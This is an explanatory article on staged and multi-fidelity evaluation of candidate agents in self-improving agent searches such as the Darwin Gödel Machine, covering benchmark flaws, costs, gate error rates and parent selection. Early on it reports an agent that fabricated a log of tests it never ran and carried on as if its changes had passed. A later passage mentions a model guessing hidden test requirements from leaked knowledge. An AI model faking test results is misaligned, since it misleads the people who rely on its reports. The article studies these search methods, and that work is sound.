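# Staged and Multi-Fidelity Evaluation of Candidate Agents in Self-Improving Agent Search

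## What does it mean to score a candidate agent?

Self-improving agent search builds AI systems by having a program rewrite its own code repeatedly, using results on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking) to choose which versions to build on. Most of the work so far concerns coding agents, which are programs that write and repair software. One search can produce dozens of versions, and evaluating a version takes far more computation than producing one. Researchers therefore test most versions on a handful of tasks and run the large tests only on those that look promising. This is called staged or multi-fidelity evaluation.

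In 2003, before language models made self-rewriting programs practical, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change raised its expected future reward. Such proofs are out of reach for ordinary software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with benchmark results, which are a much less reliable sign that a change is an improvement.

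### The agent and the search cycle

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. The scaffold is everything around the model, and some engineers call it a "harness". The model only produces text, so the scaffold gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes, returns their output and determines when to stop. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A search over scaffolds changes only Σ.

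Zhang and colleagues start with a deliberately simple agent, a language model with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. At first, the archive of earlier agents contains only this one. Each cycle begins by choosing a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being chosen rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never drops to zero.

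The parent then reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature for itself. The system gives this proposal back to the parent as a programming task on the parent's own code. The resulting variant is the candidate. The system runs it on benchmark tasks, and its score is the share it solves. If the candidate compiles and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. Otherwise, the system discards it.

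The main experiments ran for 80 cycles, with one new agent per cycle, and the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The rise came from ordinary changes. Later agents could view a file by line numbers and replace an exact string, while the first agent had to view or replace whole files. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had another model pick the best.

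The score also governs the choice of parents, so an error in it affects later generations. An agent that got lucky on its tests keeps its inflated score in the archive and continues to be chosen as a parent because of it. Unlucky agents have some protection, since a low score never rules an agent out. At cycles 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included agents that scored below their parents. Zhang and colleagues interpret these dips as stepping stones that a greedier search would have missed. Some of the dips may also have been bad luck on the tests, and a single score is not enough to tell a worse agent from an unlucky one.

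Zhang and colleagues also explicitly assume that an agent that does better on coding tasks should be better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. This seems reasonable, but the benchmark consists of bugs in other people's code, so the score measures skill at self-modification only indirectly.

The score also has to come from outside the agent. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's account of a system it developed with a university laboratory, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent went on as if its changes had passed.

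### SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

Two benchmarks recur in this research. SWE-bench Verified has 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) that the project's maintainers have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and are there to detect whether the agent has broken something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

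SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of the original 2023 SWE-bench, in which vague descriptions and over-specific tests made some tasks impossible. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, kept 500, and released them in August 2024. Flawed tasks remained, however. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct solutions or require things the description never mentions. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks, because these had been in its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and told other developers to do the same.

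By then, scores were also nearing the maximum. GPT-5 had reached 74.9% in August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and the record was 80.9% when the audit came out. Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), scored 93.9% in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own model tests, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

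In July 2026 OpenAI also stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had suggested. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The company named no successor, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* noted. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

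Memorization seems to matter less for a search over scaffolds than for a comparison of models, because all candidates in a search normally use the same model on the benchmark, and whatever it remembers from training is available to each of them. Broken tasks do more obvious damage, and the audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, about a sixth, are seriously flawed. Testing on a task that no candidate can pass costs money and doesn't help the search rank candidates. Memorization may still distort the ranking if one scaffold leads the model to use more of what it remembers than another does. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning used knowledge of a later software release to guess what the hidden tests required. A scaffold that encouraged such guessing would score higher without being better at software engineering.

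The second benchmark, Polyglot, comes from the makers of Aider, an open-source coding assistant. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes it as 225 of the hardest C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust exercises from Exercism, a site for learning to program. Solving them mostly means writing one file from scratch, with less searching through a large project than SWE-bench requires. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, Aider's makers kept exercises that at most three of seven top models had solved, aiming for top models to score between 5% and 50%.

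That aim did not hold for long, as GPT-5 scored 88% in August 2025. In June 2026 it still ranked first on Steel.dev's *Aider*, a copy of the public leaderboard, probably because people had stopped entering newer models. These scores are not comparable with those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the leaderboard gives a model a second attempt after showing it the test results from its first. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and showed the agent no test results. Under that rule, their search raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%.

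Both benchmarks are therefore no longer useful for measuring the best models, yet many of the published searches depend on them. Those searches used older models, so the starting agent still had plenty of room to improve. A search that started today from a model scoring above 90% would have only a few dozen tasks left on which a better scaffold could improve the score, and many of those may be broken.

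### Runs, full evaluations and fidelity

The resources spent on scoring an agent are counted in evaluation runs. A run is one agent attempting one task once. In Epoch AI's set-up for SWE-bench Verified, each run takes place in a software container without network access. Epoch AI also deletes the project's history after the issue, because it contains the human fix. The agent investigates and edits the code, and the tests run after it finishes. The model may use up to 2 million tokens (word fragments) per run, not counting text it re-reads from a cache, but runs rarely come near that limit.

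A full evaluation scores a candidate on every task available to the search. For SWE-bench Verified that means 500 runs, or 484 at Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks that do not work reliably on its machines. Fully evaluating 80 candidates on all 500 tasks would take 40,000 runs, so hardly anyone does it.

Fidelity is how closely a cheaper measurement matches the full evaluation it replaces. There are several ways to trade it for money:

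- The search can use fewer tasks, say 10 in place of 500.
- Where a careful evaluation would run each task several times and average the results, a cheap one makes fewer repeats or none.
- A cheaper language model can stand in for the one that the finished agent will use.
- The system can cut each run short after a set number of steps and grade whatever the agent has produced by then.
- A predicted score, worked out from the candidate's code or from a few early results, can take the place of some or all of the runs.

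These savings introduce different kinds of error. Using fewer tasks or repeats mostly adds chance error, which more runs would reduce. Using a cheaper model can introduce a bias that no number of runs will remove, because a scaffold that suits one model may help another much less. Zhang and colleagues took the first and best agents from their SWE-bench search and tested them with other models on 200 tasks. With o3-mini, a small model, the changes to the scaffold raised the score by 10 points, from 23.0% to 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same changes raised it by 40.5 points, from 19.0% to 59.5%. Screening with o3-mini would have ranked these two agents correctly, but it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

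### Why a score is an estimate

Suppose that an agent would solve 40% of tasks in the long run. Give it ten tasks and it may well solve four. But about one time in six it will solve two or fewer, and about one time in six it will solve six or more. The usual measure of this scatter is the standard error. For an agent with a true success rate p, tested once on each of n randomly chosen tasks, it is

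SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For p = 0.4 this gives the following values, where the last column is the range that should contain roughly 95% of measured scores.

| Tasks | Standard error | Usual range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 10% to 70% |
| 60 | 6.3 points | 28% to 52% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 33% to 47% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 36% to 44% |

The standard error of a candidate's score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The first few dozen tasks therefore improve precision much more than the last few hundred. This is the basic statistical reason for testing in stages, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its sets of 10, 60 and 200 tasks.

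Nobody knows p, so people substitute the measured score. This works tolerably for scores in the middle of the range but badly for scores near 0% or 100%. For an agent that solves none of ten tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the agent's true rate could easily be 10% or 20%.

The formula also combines two sources of chance. Ten tasks may happen to be easier than the benchmark as a whole, and the model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose one agent always solves the same 200 of the 500 tasks and always fails the other 300, while a second agent has a 40% chance of solving each task. On ten random tasks, their scores vary by almost the same amount. On all 500, the first agent always scores exactly 40%, while the second agent's score has a standard error of 2.2 points. Real agents fall somewhere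 between these extremes, so 2.2 points is an upper limit on the standard error for repeated full evaluations of one agent on the same 500 tasks, provided the runs are independent. As an estimate of performance on new tasks of the same kind, the first agent's score also has a standard error of about 2.2 points, or more if the agent tends to solve or fail tasks from the same project together.

In the Polyglot search, for example, Zhang and colleagues scored candidates on at most 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of those tasks but 30.7% of the full benchmark. At that success rate, the standard error on 50 tasks is about 6.5 points, so chance could easily produce a drop of 7.3 points. The starting agent, which nobody had picked for its score, scored almost the same on both, with 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark.

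## Why can one search cost tens of thousands of dollars?

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It produced 80 new agents, at about $275 each. Nearly all of this money was spent on testing the agents rather than writing them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two cut-down versions of the search for comparison, which cost about $10,000 each. In one, the starting agent did all the modifying, so improvements never fed back into the process. The other kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent.

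The money goes to AI companies, which charge for their models by the token. Evaluating an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or $5.83 per task. Evaluating one on 60 Polyglot tasks costs $5 with o3-mini, or about 8 cents per task.

### Reconstructing the bill

Zhang and colleagues do not itemise the $22,000, but their other figures allow a rough reconstruction. Every new agent first attempts 10 tasks. Agents that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and a few of the best attempt a further 140, which makes 200. In the SWE-bench run 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, or 41 of the 80. At $5.83 per run, the bill looks like this:

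| Item | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80 agents on the first 10 tasks | 800 | $4,700 |
| 41 agents on 50 more tasks | 2,050 | $12,000 |
| Everything else | unknown | $5,300 |
| Reported total | | $22,000 |

"Everything else" includes the 140-task tests (about $817 per agent), the starting agent's tests, and the self-modifications. If one self-modification costs about as much as one evaluation run on a single task, all 80 cost less than $500. The rest would pay for 140-task tests of five or six agents.

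The two comparison searches provide a check on this arithmetic. In each, 26 of the 80 new agents (32.5%) could still edit code. The same calculation gives $12,250 for their first 60 tasks alone, more than the reported $10,000. So $5.83 per task is probably too high for those searches, where many agents were broken and may have stopped after a few steps. If the same is true of the main run, its first 10 tasks cost less than the table shows, and more of the money went to its later and better agents.

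The difference in cost also matters when comparing the searches' results. Zhang and colleagues gave all three searches 80 cycles, but the full system cost more than twice as much as either of the others. It reached 50.0%, against 39.0% with a fixed modifying agent and 23.0% without an archive. They argue that a costly method that keeps improving is better than a cheap one that stalls. The gains of the search with a fixed modifying agent did taper off early, so spending another $12,000 on it might have improved it little, but the experiment did not test this.

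Without any screening, testing 80 agents on 200 tasks each would have cost about $93,000, and testing them on all 500 would have cost about $233,000. Much of the saving comes from the first 10 tasks, which kept 39 agents from going on to the next 50. Running those 39 agents on the 50 tasks would have cost about $11,400.

Even with screening, $22,000 is a lot to pay for one SWE-bench result, and three runs would have cost about $66,000. Zhang and colleagues did repeat their cheaper Polyglot search, and three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

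### Why testing costs more than writing

A parent writes a new agent in one session, and the search then tests that agent in 10 to 200 sessions. If a self-modification costs g and an evaluation run costs c, then an agent tested on n tasks costs

g + nc.

When g and c are equal, testing makes up 91% of the cost at 10 tasks, 98% at 60 and 99.5% at 200.

An edit and an evaluation run seem to cost similar amounts when the tasks involve programming. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a successor in which an agent can also learn from the attempts of agents in other lineages. They counted the tokens used by each step of a Polyglot search and found broadly similar totals for an edit and an evaluation run.

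In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) report costs that let us estimate how much of a search's bill goes to testing. They reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and compared it with their own method, which runs no benchmark tasks during the search. Their method made about 80 self-modification attempts for $8, or 10 cents each. The Darwin Gödel Machine made about 25 in a run that cost $45. If those attempts also cost 10 cents each, they came to $2.50, and about 94% of the bill went to testing.

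Evaluation uses a smaller share of the tokens when the tasks are short. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of search to other work, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a robot. They estimate that 100 cycles use 33 million tokens for self-modification and 50.6 million for evaluation, or only about 60% for evaluation. The initial agent judges a paper with a single call to a model. Each judgement uses about 5,000 tokens, while a self-modification uses about 330,000, as many as 66 judgements. Evaluation's true share is probably below 60%, because the estimate assumes that every agent goes through the full set of tasks, while the search actually stops testing an agent that gets all of its first 10 papers wrong.

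The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot search may be another exception. With o3-mini, testing 80 agents on 60 tasks each would cost only $400. But the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves, and at $5.83 per session, 80 modifications would cost $467, slightly more than the tests. The $5.83 price is a guess, since it comes from SWE-bench runs, but screening probably saves little money when the tests are this cheap.

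### Why the bill can grow during a search

The cost of a run changes as the search modifies the agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent. Some of the improvements make an agent do more work, such as attempting a task several times. Three attempts use at least three times as many tokens as one similar attempt, and an agent's descendants also make repeated attempts unless a later edit removes that step.

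Screening then concentrates the testing on these agents. Only the agents with the best scores go through 200 tasks, and they are often among the most expensive to run. If a run costs $4 with an early agent and $10 with a late one, a 200-task test costs $800 for the early agent and $2,000 for the late one. This may explain part of the gap between the $22,000 search and the $10,000 ones. The main search put 15 more agents through the 50-task stage than either comparison search did, but at $5.83 per run that adds only about $4,400. The other $7,600 must come mostly from 140-task tests, more expensive runs, or both.

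Running costs don't affect which agents become parents, so nothing in the search discourages agents from spending more. A change that triples the cost of a run and adds one point to the score therefore counts as an improvement.

Higher spending does not reliably mean a better agent, though. Zhang and colleagues report that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that token use by coding agents in general varies a lot from run to run, and that accuracy does not rise steadily with it.

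The survey also recommends separating the cost of finding an agent from the cost of using it. If the search costs C_evolve, one use costs C_use, and people use the agent N times, then the full cost per use is

C_use + C_evolve / N.

Spread over 10,000 tasks, a $22,000 search adds $2.20 per task. A scaffold that costs $5 more per task than a simpler one adds more than twice as much, so for a widely used agent the running cost can matter more than the search cost.

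### What later searches cost

Later systems are hard to compare, because their authors report costs in dollars, tokens or hours.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) modify agents in pairs that share their experience. A run cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench Verified and $1,500 on Polyglot, and they name benchmark evaluation as the main expense. To stay within budget, they used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two-thirds of the SWE-bench search and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. Testing all 60 agents on 60 tasks each would cost $22,200 with Sonnet alone and $12,200 with this mixture. Scores from before and after the switch come from different models, so they are not directly comparable unless the search retests the older agents.

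*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the programs that grade agents improve alongside the agents. It measures cost in "blended" tokens, which count each token the model writes as five tokens it reads, because written tokens cost more. The searches for paper-writing and proof-writing agents used between 21.5 million and 221.8 million blended tokens. These figures count tokens only until the chosen agent first reached its best estimated score, so a complete run can cost more.

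| Search | Model used for testing | New agents | Evaluation runs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | about 3,700 (reconstructed) | $22,000 |
| Group-Evolving Agents, SWE-bench Verified | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 10 to 60 per agent, more for the top two | $13,000 |
| Group-Evolving Agents, Polyglot | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 to 60 per agent | $1,500 |
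| Hyperagents, paper review and robotics | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | up to 106 per agent | 83.6 million tokens |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 200 | 96 hours on 8 GPUs |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 200 | 40 hours on 8 GPUs |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, robotics | Nemotron 3 Ultra | about 21 | 125 | 53.8 million blended tokens |
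| Darwin Gödel Machine rerun, SWE-bench Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 25 | 810 | $45 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine rerun, SWE-bench Pro | Qwen-3.7-Plus | about 28 | 820 | $125 |

Searches can be expensive even when the model is free. Liu and colleagues ran an open-weight model on their own hardware, and their SWE-bench search took about 770 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1,500 for only 200 evaluation runs, or more than $7 per run. They say the expense limited how many independent searches they could report.

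The number of runs is also an imperfect guide to cost. Ren and colleagues reran both the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which assigns tests one task at a time. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the successor made 800 runs, almost as many as the older system, but it used 2.1 billion tokens instead of 2.9 billion and cost $30, a third less.

### Cheaper models or longer tasks?

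Models of a given ability have become cheaper, but researchers have moved to benchmarks with longer and harder tasks, which raise the cost of a run.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between $350 for SWE-bench and $5 for Polyglot to task complexity, but they also used different models on the two benchmarks. Weng and colleagues give prices for both benchmarks with the same model, which helps separate the two effects. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $370 and 60 Polyglot tasks cost $60. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they cost $120 and $20. SWE-bench was about six times as expensive with either model. The $350 and $5 figures differ by a factor of 70, so if the tasks account for a factor of six, the model accounts for a factor of about 12. The Polyglot prices are consistent with this, since Sonnet 4.5 cost 12 times as much as o3-mini on the same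 number of tasks. The scaffolds differed, so such close agreement is partly luck, but the choice of model probably mattered more than the choice of benchmark.

Newer models are not always cheaper to run. Sixty SWE-bench tasks cost $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $370 with its much stronger successor, Sonnet 4.5.

The large savings came from switching to cheaper models. In the reruns by Ren and colleagues, a run cost less than 6 cents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 15 cents with Qwen-3.7-Plus, including self-modification. A run in the original search cost $5.83, about a hundred times the DeepSeek figure. Costs fell even though the reruns used SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than the SWE-bench Verified benchmark used in the original search. The model had also improved. With it, the starting agent solved 60.0% of the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 20.0% on SWE-bench Verified at the start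 of the original search.

The cost of a whole search fell from $22,000 to $45, a factor of nearly 500. The rerun made between a quarter and a fifth as many evaluation runs, and the lower price per run accounts for the rest. Each run was cheap even though it used about 3.6 million tokens, because those tokens cost an average of 1.6 cents per million. Most of them were probably text that the model re-read from a cache, which providers discount steeply. Ren and colleagues' own method used far fewer tokens, at about 10 cents per million.

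For researchers willing to use a cheap model, falling prices have affected the cost of a run much more than longer tasks have. The saving per run was about a hundredfold, while the largest difference between benchmarks that these figures isolate is sixfold. The evidence does not show whether this also holds for searches that use the best model available. Iacob and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long, original engineering tasks, but budgeted the search in tokens rather than dollars. Settling the question would require prices for the same agent with an old and a new model, on both an old and a new benchmark.

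Running time has fallen much less than cost. The original run took about two weeks for 80 agents, or roughly four hours per agent. The DeepSeek rerun took 43 hours for about 25 agents, or a little under two hours per agent. Ren and colleagues could afford to run the Darwin Gödel Machine three times with DeepSeek, but each run still took nearly two days. Three runs would once have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

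## How do staged evaluations decide which agents get more tests?

A staged evaluation needs rules, called gates, for deciding whether an agent goes on to the next, more expensive set of tasks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) used gates slightly before the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It uses language models to improve programs for problems where a computer can check the answer automatically. According to *AlphaEvolve*, a blog post by the software company Composio, the system has an "evaluation cascade" in which programs face increasingly hard tests. In Google Cloud's developer guide, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, these tests are arranged in tiers, with checks that a program behaves correctly and respects its constraints coming before the third tier, which measures how good its solution is.

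Gates suit programs of this kind because a program that fails a correctness test is usually wrong, and running it again would give the same result. A coding agent that fails ten tasks, however, may be bad or just unlucky. Google Cloud also advises developers to report the share of tests passed, because a program that passes four out of five is closer to correct than one that passes none, but SWE-bench gives no such partial credit.

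### The Darwin Gödel Machine's gates

On SWE-bench, the stages of 10, 50 and 140 tasks work as follows:

1. The first 10 tasks, which are the same for every agent, check that it can still edit a codebase. An agent could show this without solving any of them.
2. Zhang and colleagues based the next 50 on SWE-bench-verified-mini, a small set meant to represent the whole benchmark.
3. An agent attempts the last 140 only if it has solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive.

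More than 40% of 60 tasks means at least 25. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% figure as a heuristic after seeing how noisy their preliminary runs were.

The starting agent solves 20% of tasks, so early in the search an agent must solve about twice as many to meet the last step's 40% threshold and get the extra tests. Once two agents in the archive score 50%, the threshold hardly matters, and whether an agent gets the extra tests depends on its ranking.

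Polyglot has one gate with a numerical threshold. An agent must solve more than 40% of 10 tasks, meaning at least five, to move on to a set of 50. That threshold is high for a benchmark on which the starting agent solves 14% of tasks.

### How later systems changed the rules

Group-Evolving Agents (Weng et al.) keeps the small SWE-bench stages but makes passing the first one depend on the score. It discards an agent that does not compile or that solves none of the first 10 tasks. The top two agents from the 50-task stage attempt the full benchmark, whatever their scores.

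On Polyglot, only 10 tasks guide the search. An agent that solves more than 40% of them then attempts 50 separate tasks, which measure its performance but don't guide the search. This keeps the 50 tasks a fair test, but it leaves the search with very little information for choosing parents. An agent that solves 88% of tasks on average will solve nine or ten of the 10 about two-thirds of the time, so several agents will probably be tied late in the search.

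The published scores probably include the 10 tasks that guided the search as well as the 50 kept separate. Weng and colleagues report 88.3% for their own method and 68.3% for their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. These percentages match 53 and 41 tasks out of 60, but no whole number of tasks out of 50.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues keep the 40% gate for Polyglot and use much lower gates in other domains. A paper-review agent is tested on the full 100 papers if it gets at least one of 10 answers right. The same rule applies to agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. An agent that designs robot rewards gets three attempts at one task, and three more if any result is non-zero.

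These low gates filter out broken agents but few others. An agent that guessed "accept" or "reject" at random would fail the paper gate about once in a thousand tries. The gate is good at detecting failures like that of the starting agent, which scored zero on paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format. When one search covers several kinds of work, an agent that fails the first stage in any of them misses the larger tests in all of them.

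The code documentation for HyperAgents' *evolution loop* gives the same thresholds. It also describes a check before any test, in which the system tries to import the new agent's code and skips the evaluation if the import fails.

Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, take a different approach, with gates that look for particular ways in which a score can mislead. Their system tests each candidate on a random subset of the training tasks, makes several attempts at each, and then applies these gates in order:

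- **Validity.** If the test environment crashes or times out, the system repairs it and tries again, so the candidate does not take the blame.
- **Activation.** Each change to the scaffold includes a signal that fires when the new code runs. The system rejects a candidate whose signal never fires.
- **Significance.** The candidate must beat its parent on the same tasks by at least 1.96 standard errors.

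In their introduction, Luo and colleagues list a fourth gate, which requires the candidate to outperform its parent, but the significance gate already includes this condition. Candidates that pass attempt the whole training set.

The activation gate catches candidates whose new code never runs, which a score threshold cannot do. Such a candidate behaves just like its parent, so any gain is luck. Comparing each candidate with its parent also raises the standard as the search progresses, without anyone having to choose a number like 40%. The parent doesn't need to be run again because it has already attempted every training task.

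| Search | First tests | Condition for more | Next tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 10 tasks | can edit code | 50 more |
| | 60 tasks in all | over 40%, and top two in the archive | 140 more |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 10 tasks | over 40% | set of 50 |
| Group-Evolving Agents, SWE-bench | 10 tasks | at least 1 solved | set of 50 |
| | set of 50 | top two | full benchmark |
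| Group-Evolving Agents, Polyglot | 10 tasks | over 40% | 50 separate tasks |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 10 tasks | over 40% | 50 more |
| Hyperagents, papers and mathematics | 10 tasks | at least 1 correct | 90 more |
| Hyperagents, robotics | 3 attempts | at least 1 non-zero result | 3 more |
| HarnessBank | random subset | valid, active and significantly better than parent | whole training set |

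### How often the gates are wrong

A gate can stop a good agent or let through a poor one that got lucky. Suppose the tasks are a random sample and the agent's results on them are independent. Then an agent with true success rate p solves exactly k of n tasks with probability

P(k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n. Adding up the relevant values of k gives the chance of each outcome:

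| True success rate | Solves 0 of 10 | Solves at least 5 of 10 | Solves at least 25 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 3% | 15% | 4% |
| 35% | 1% | 25% | 17% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 37% | 44% |
| 45% | 0.3% | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 62% | 92% |

When agents that solve none of 10 tasks are discarded, most of the mistakes happen early in the search. Weng and colleagues started from an agent that solved 20.0% of SWE-bench. A child that is equally good has about a one in nine chance of being discarded, and the loss is permanent because the child never enters the archive. Once agents solve 40% of tasks, an equally good child is almost never discarded.

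The Polyglot gate is much less reliable. It stops 38% of agents that can solve half the tasks and passes 15% of those that can solve only 30%. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot search solved 30.7% of the full benchmark, and an agent at that level would pass the gate about one time in six.

With 60 tasks, the gate separates agents much better but is still unreliable near the threshold. An agent with a true success rate of 35% passes 17% of the time, and one at 45% fails 26% of the time. The ranking condition has the same weakness. If the second-best agent in the archive scores 50%, a newcomer must solve at least 31 of the 60 tasks to beat it. A newcomer with a true rate of 45% succeeds 18% of the time, and one at 55% fails 26% of the time.

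The harm from a wrong decision about further testing depends on what happens to the agent afterward. On SWE-bench, wrongly giving an agent the last 140 tasks costs about $817 at the original search's prices, but the extra tests correct most of the error. Wrongly withholding them does less harm because the agent stays in the archive with its 60-task score and can still become a parent.

The correction is incomplete because the 200-task score includes the 60 tasks that got the agent through the gate. The agent with a true rate of 45% solved 31 of those 60, or 51.7%. On average, it will solve 63 of the next 140, for a total of 94 out of 200, or 47.0%. Its score would then be 2 points above its true rate, down from 6.7 points after the first 60 tasks. Using only the 140 new tasks would remove this bias but raise the standard error from 3.5 to 4.2 points.

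In one respect, these error rates are probably too high for the Darwin Gödel Machine's gates. They are calculated as if each agent attempted a new random sample of tasks, but every agent attempts the same ones. If the 10 tasks are easy, they are easy for every agent, which is like lowering the threshold. Some tasks are also so easy or hard for a given agent that its result hardly varies. An agent that always solves the same three of the 10 tasks and always fails the others will never pass the Polyglot gate, although the table gives an agent with a 30% success rate a 15% chance of passing.

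A fixed set of tasks reduces the role of luck, but it consistently favours agents that happen to suit those tasks. The Polyglot search may have made progress despite its demanding gate because the 10 tasks were easier for its agents than the benchmark as a whole.

Luo and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine without a significance gate on LiveCode, a set of programming problems. They chose the best of 15 generations based on a single attempt at each of 15 tasks. The winner scored 73.3% at first, but 53.3% when they evaluated it again.

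### From score to parent

The gates determine how precisely the search knows an agent's score, and the score then affects how many children the agent has. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's weight in the choice of parents is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is its score as a fraction and n is its number of working children. The chance of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with perfect scores are not eligible, since they have nothing left to improve on the tests.

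The part of the formula that depends on α is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The 0.5 sets its midpoint and the 10 sets its steepness. An agent with no children has a weight of 0.047 if it scores 20%, 0.269 if it scores 40%, and 0.5 if it scores 50%. The best agent in the SWE-bench search, which scored 50.0%, would have had more than ten times the weight of the starting agent if neither had any children.

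This steepness magnifies the effect of luck. Suppose an agent's true rate is 40%. On 60 tasks, one standard error is 6.3 points, so moderately good luck gives a score of 46.3%. That raises the agent's weight from 0.269 to 0.409, while equally bad luck lowers it to 0.164. Two identical agents could therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 in their chance of becoming a parent. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.7 on 200 tasks and nearly nine on 10 tasks.

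An agent's weight falls with each working child it produces. The first halves the weight, which more than cancels the lucky agent's advantage over a childless twin with a score of 40%. Because each child makes the next one less likely, an agent's number of children over a long search is roughly proportional to the square root of its sigmoid value. A 52% advantage in weight therefore shrinks towards an advantage of about 23% in number of children. But only working children count, so a lucky agent whose edits usually break its offspring keeps its high weight, and the search can waste many cycles on it.

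The midpoint of 0.5 suited a search whose scores ran from 20% to 50%, but the curve flattens at higher scores. Going from 20% to 30% multiplies the weight by 2.5, while going from 60% to 70% multiplies it by only 1.2. If a current model already solved 60% of the tasks at the start, the search would hardly favour better agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) avoids this by setting the midpoint to the average of the three highest scores in the archive, so the steep part of the curve moves up as the agents improve.

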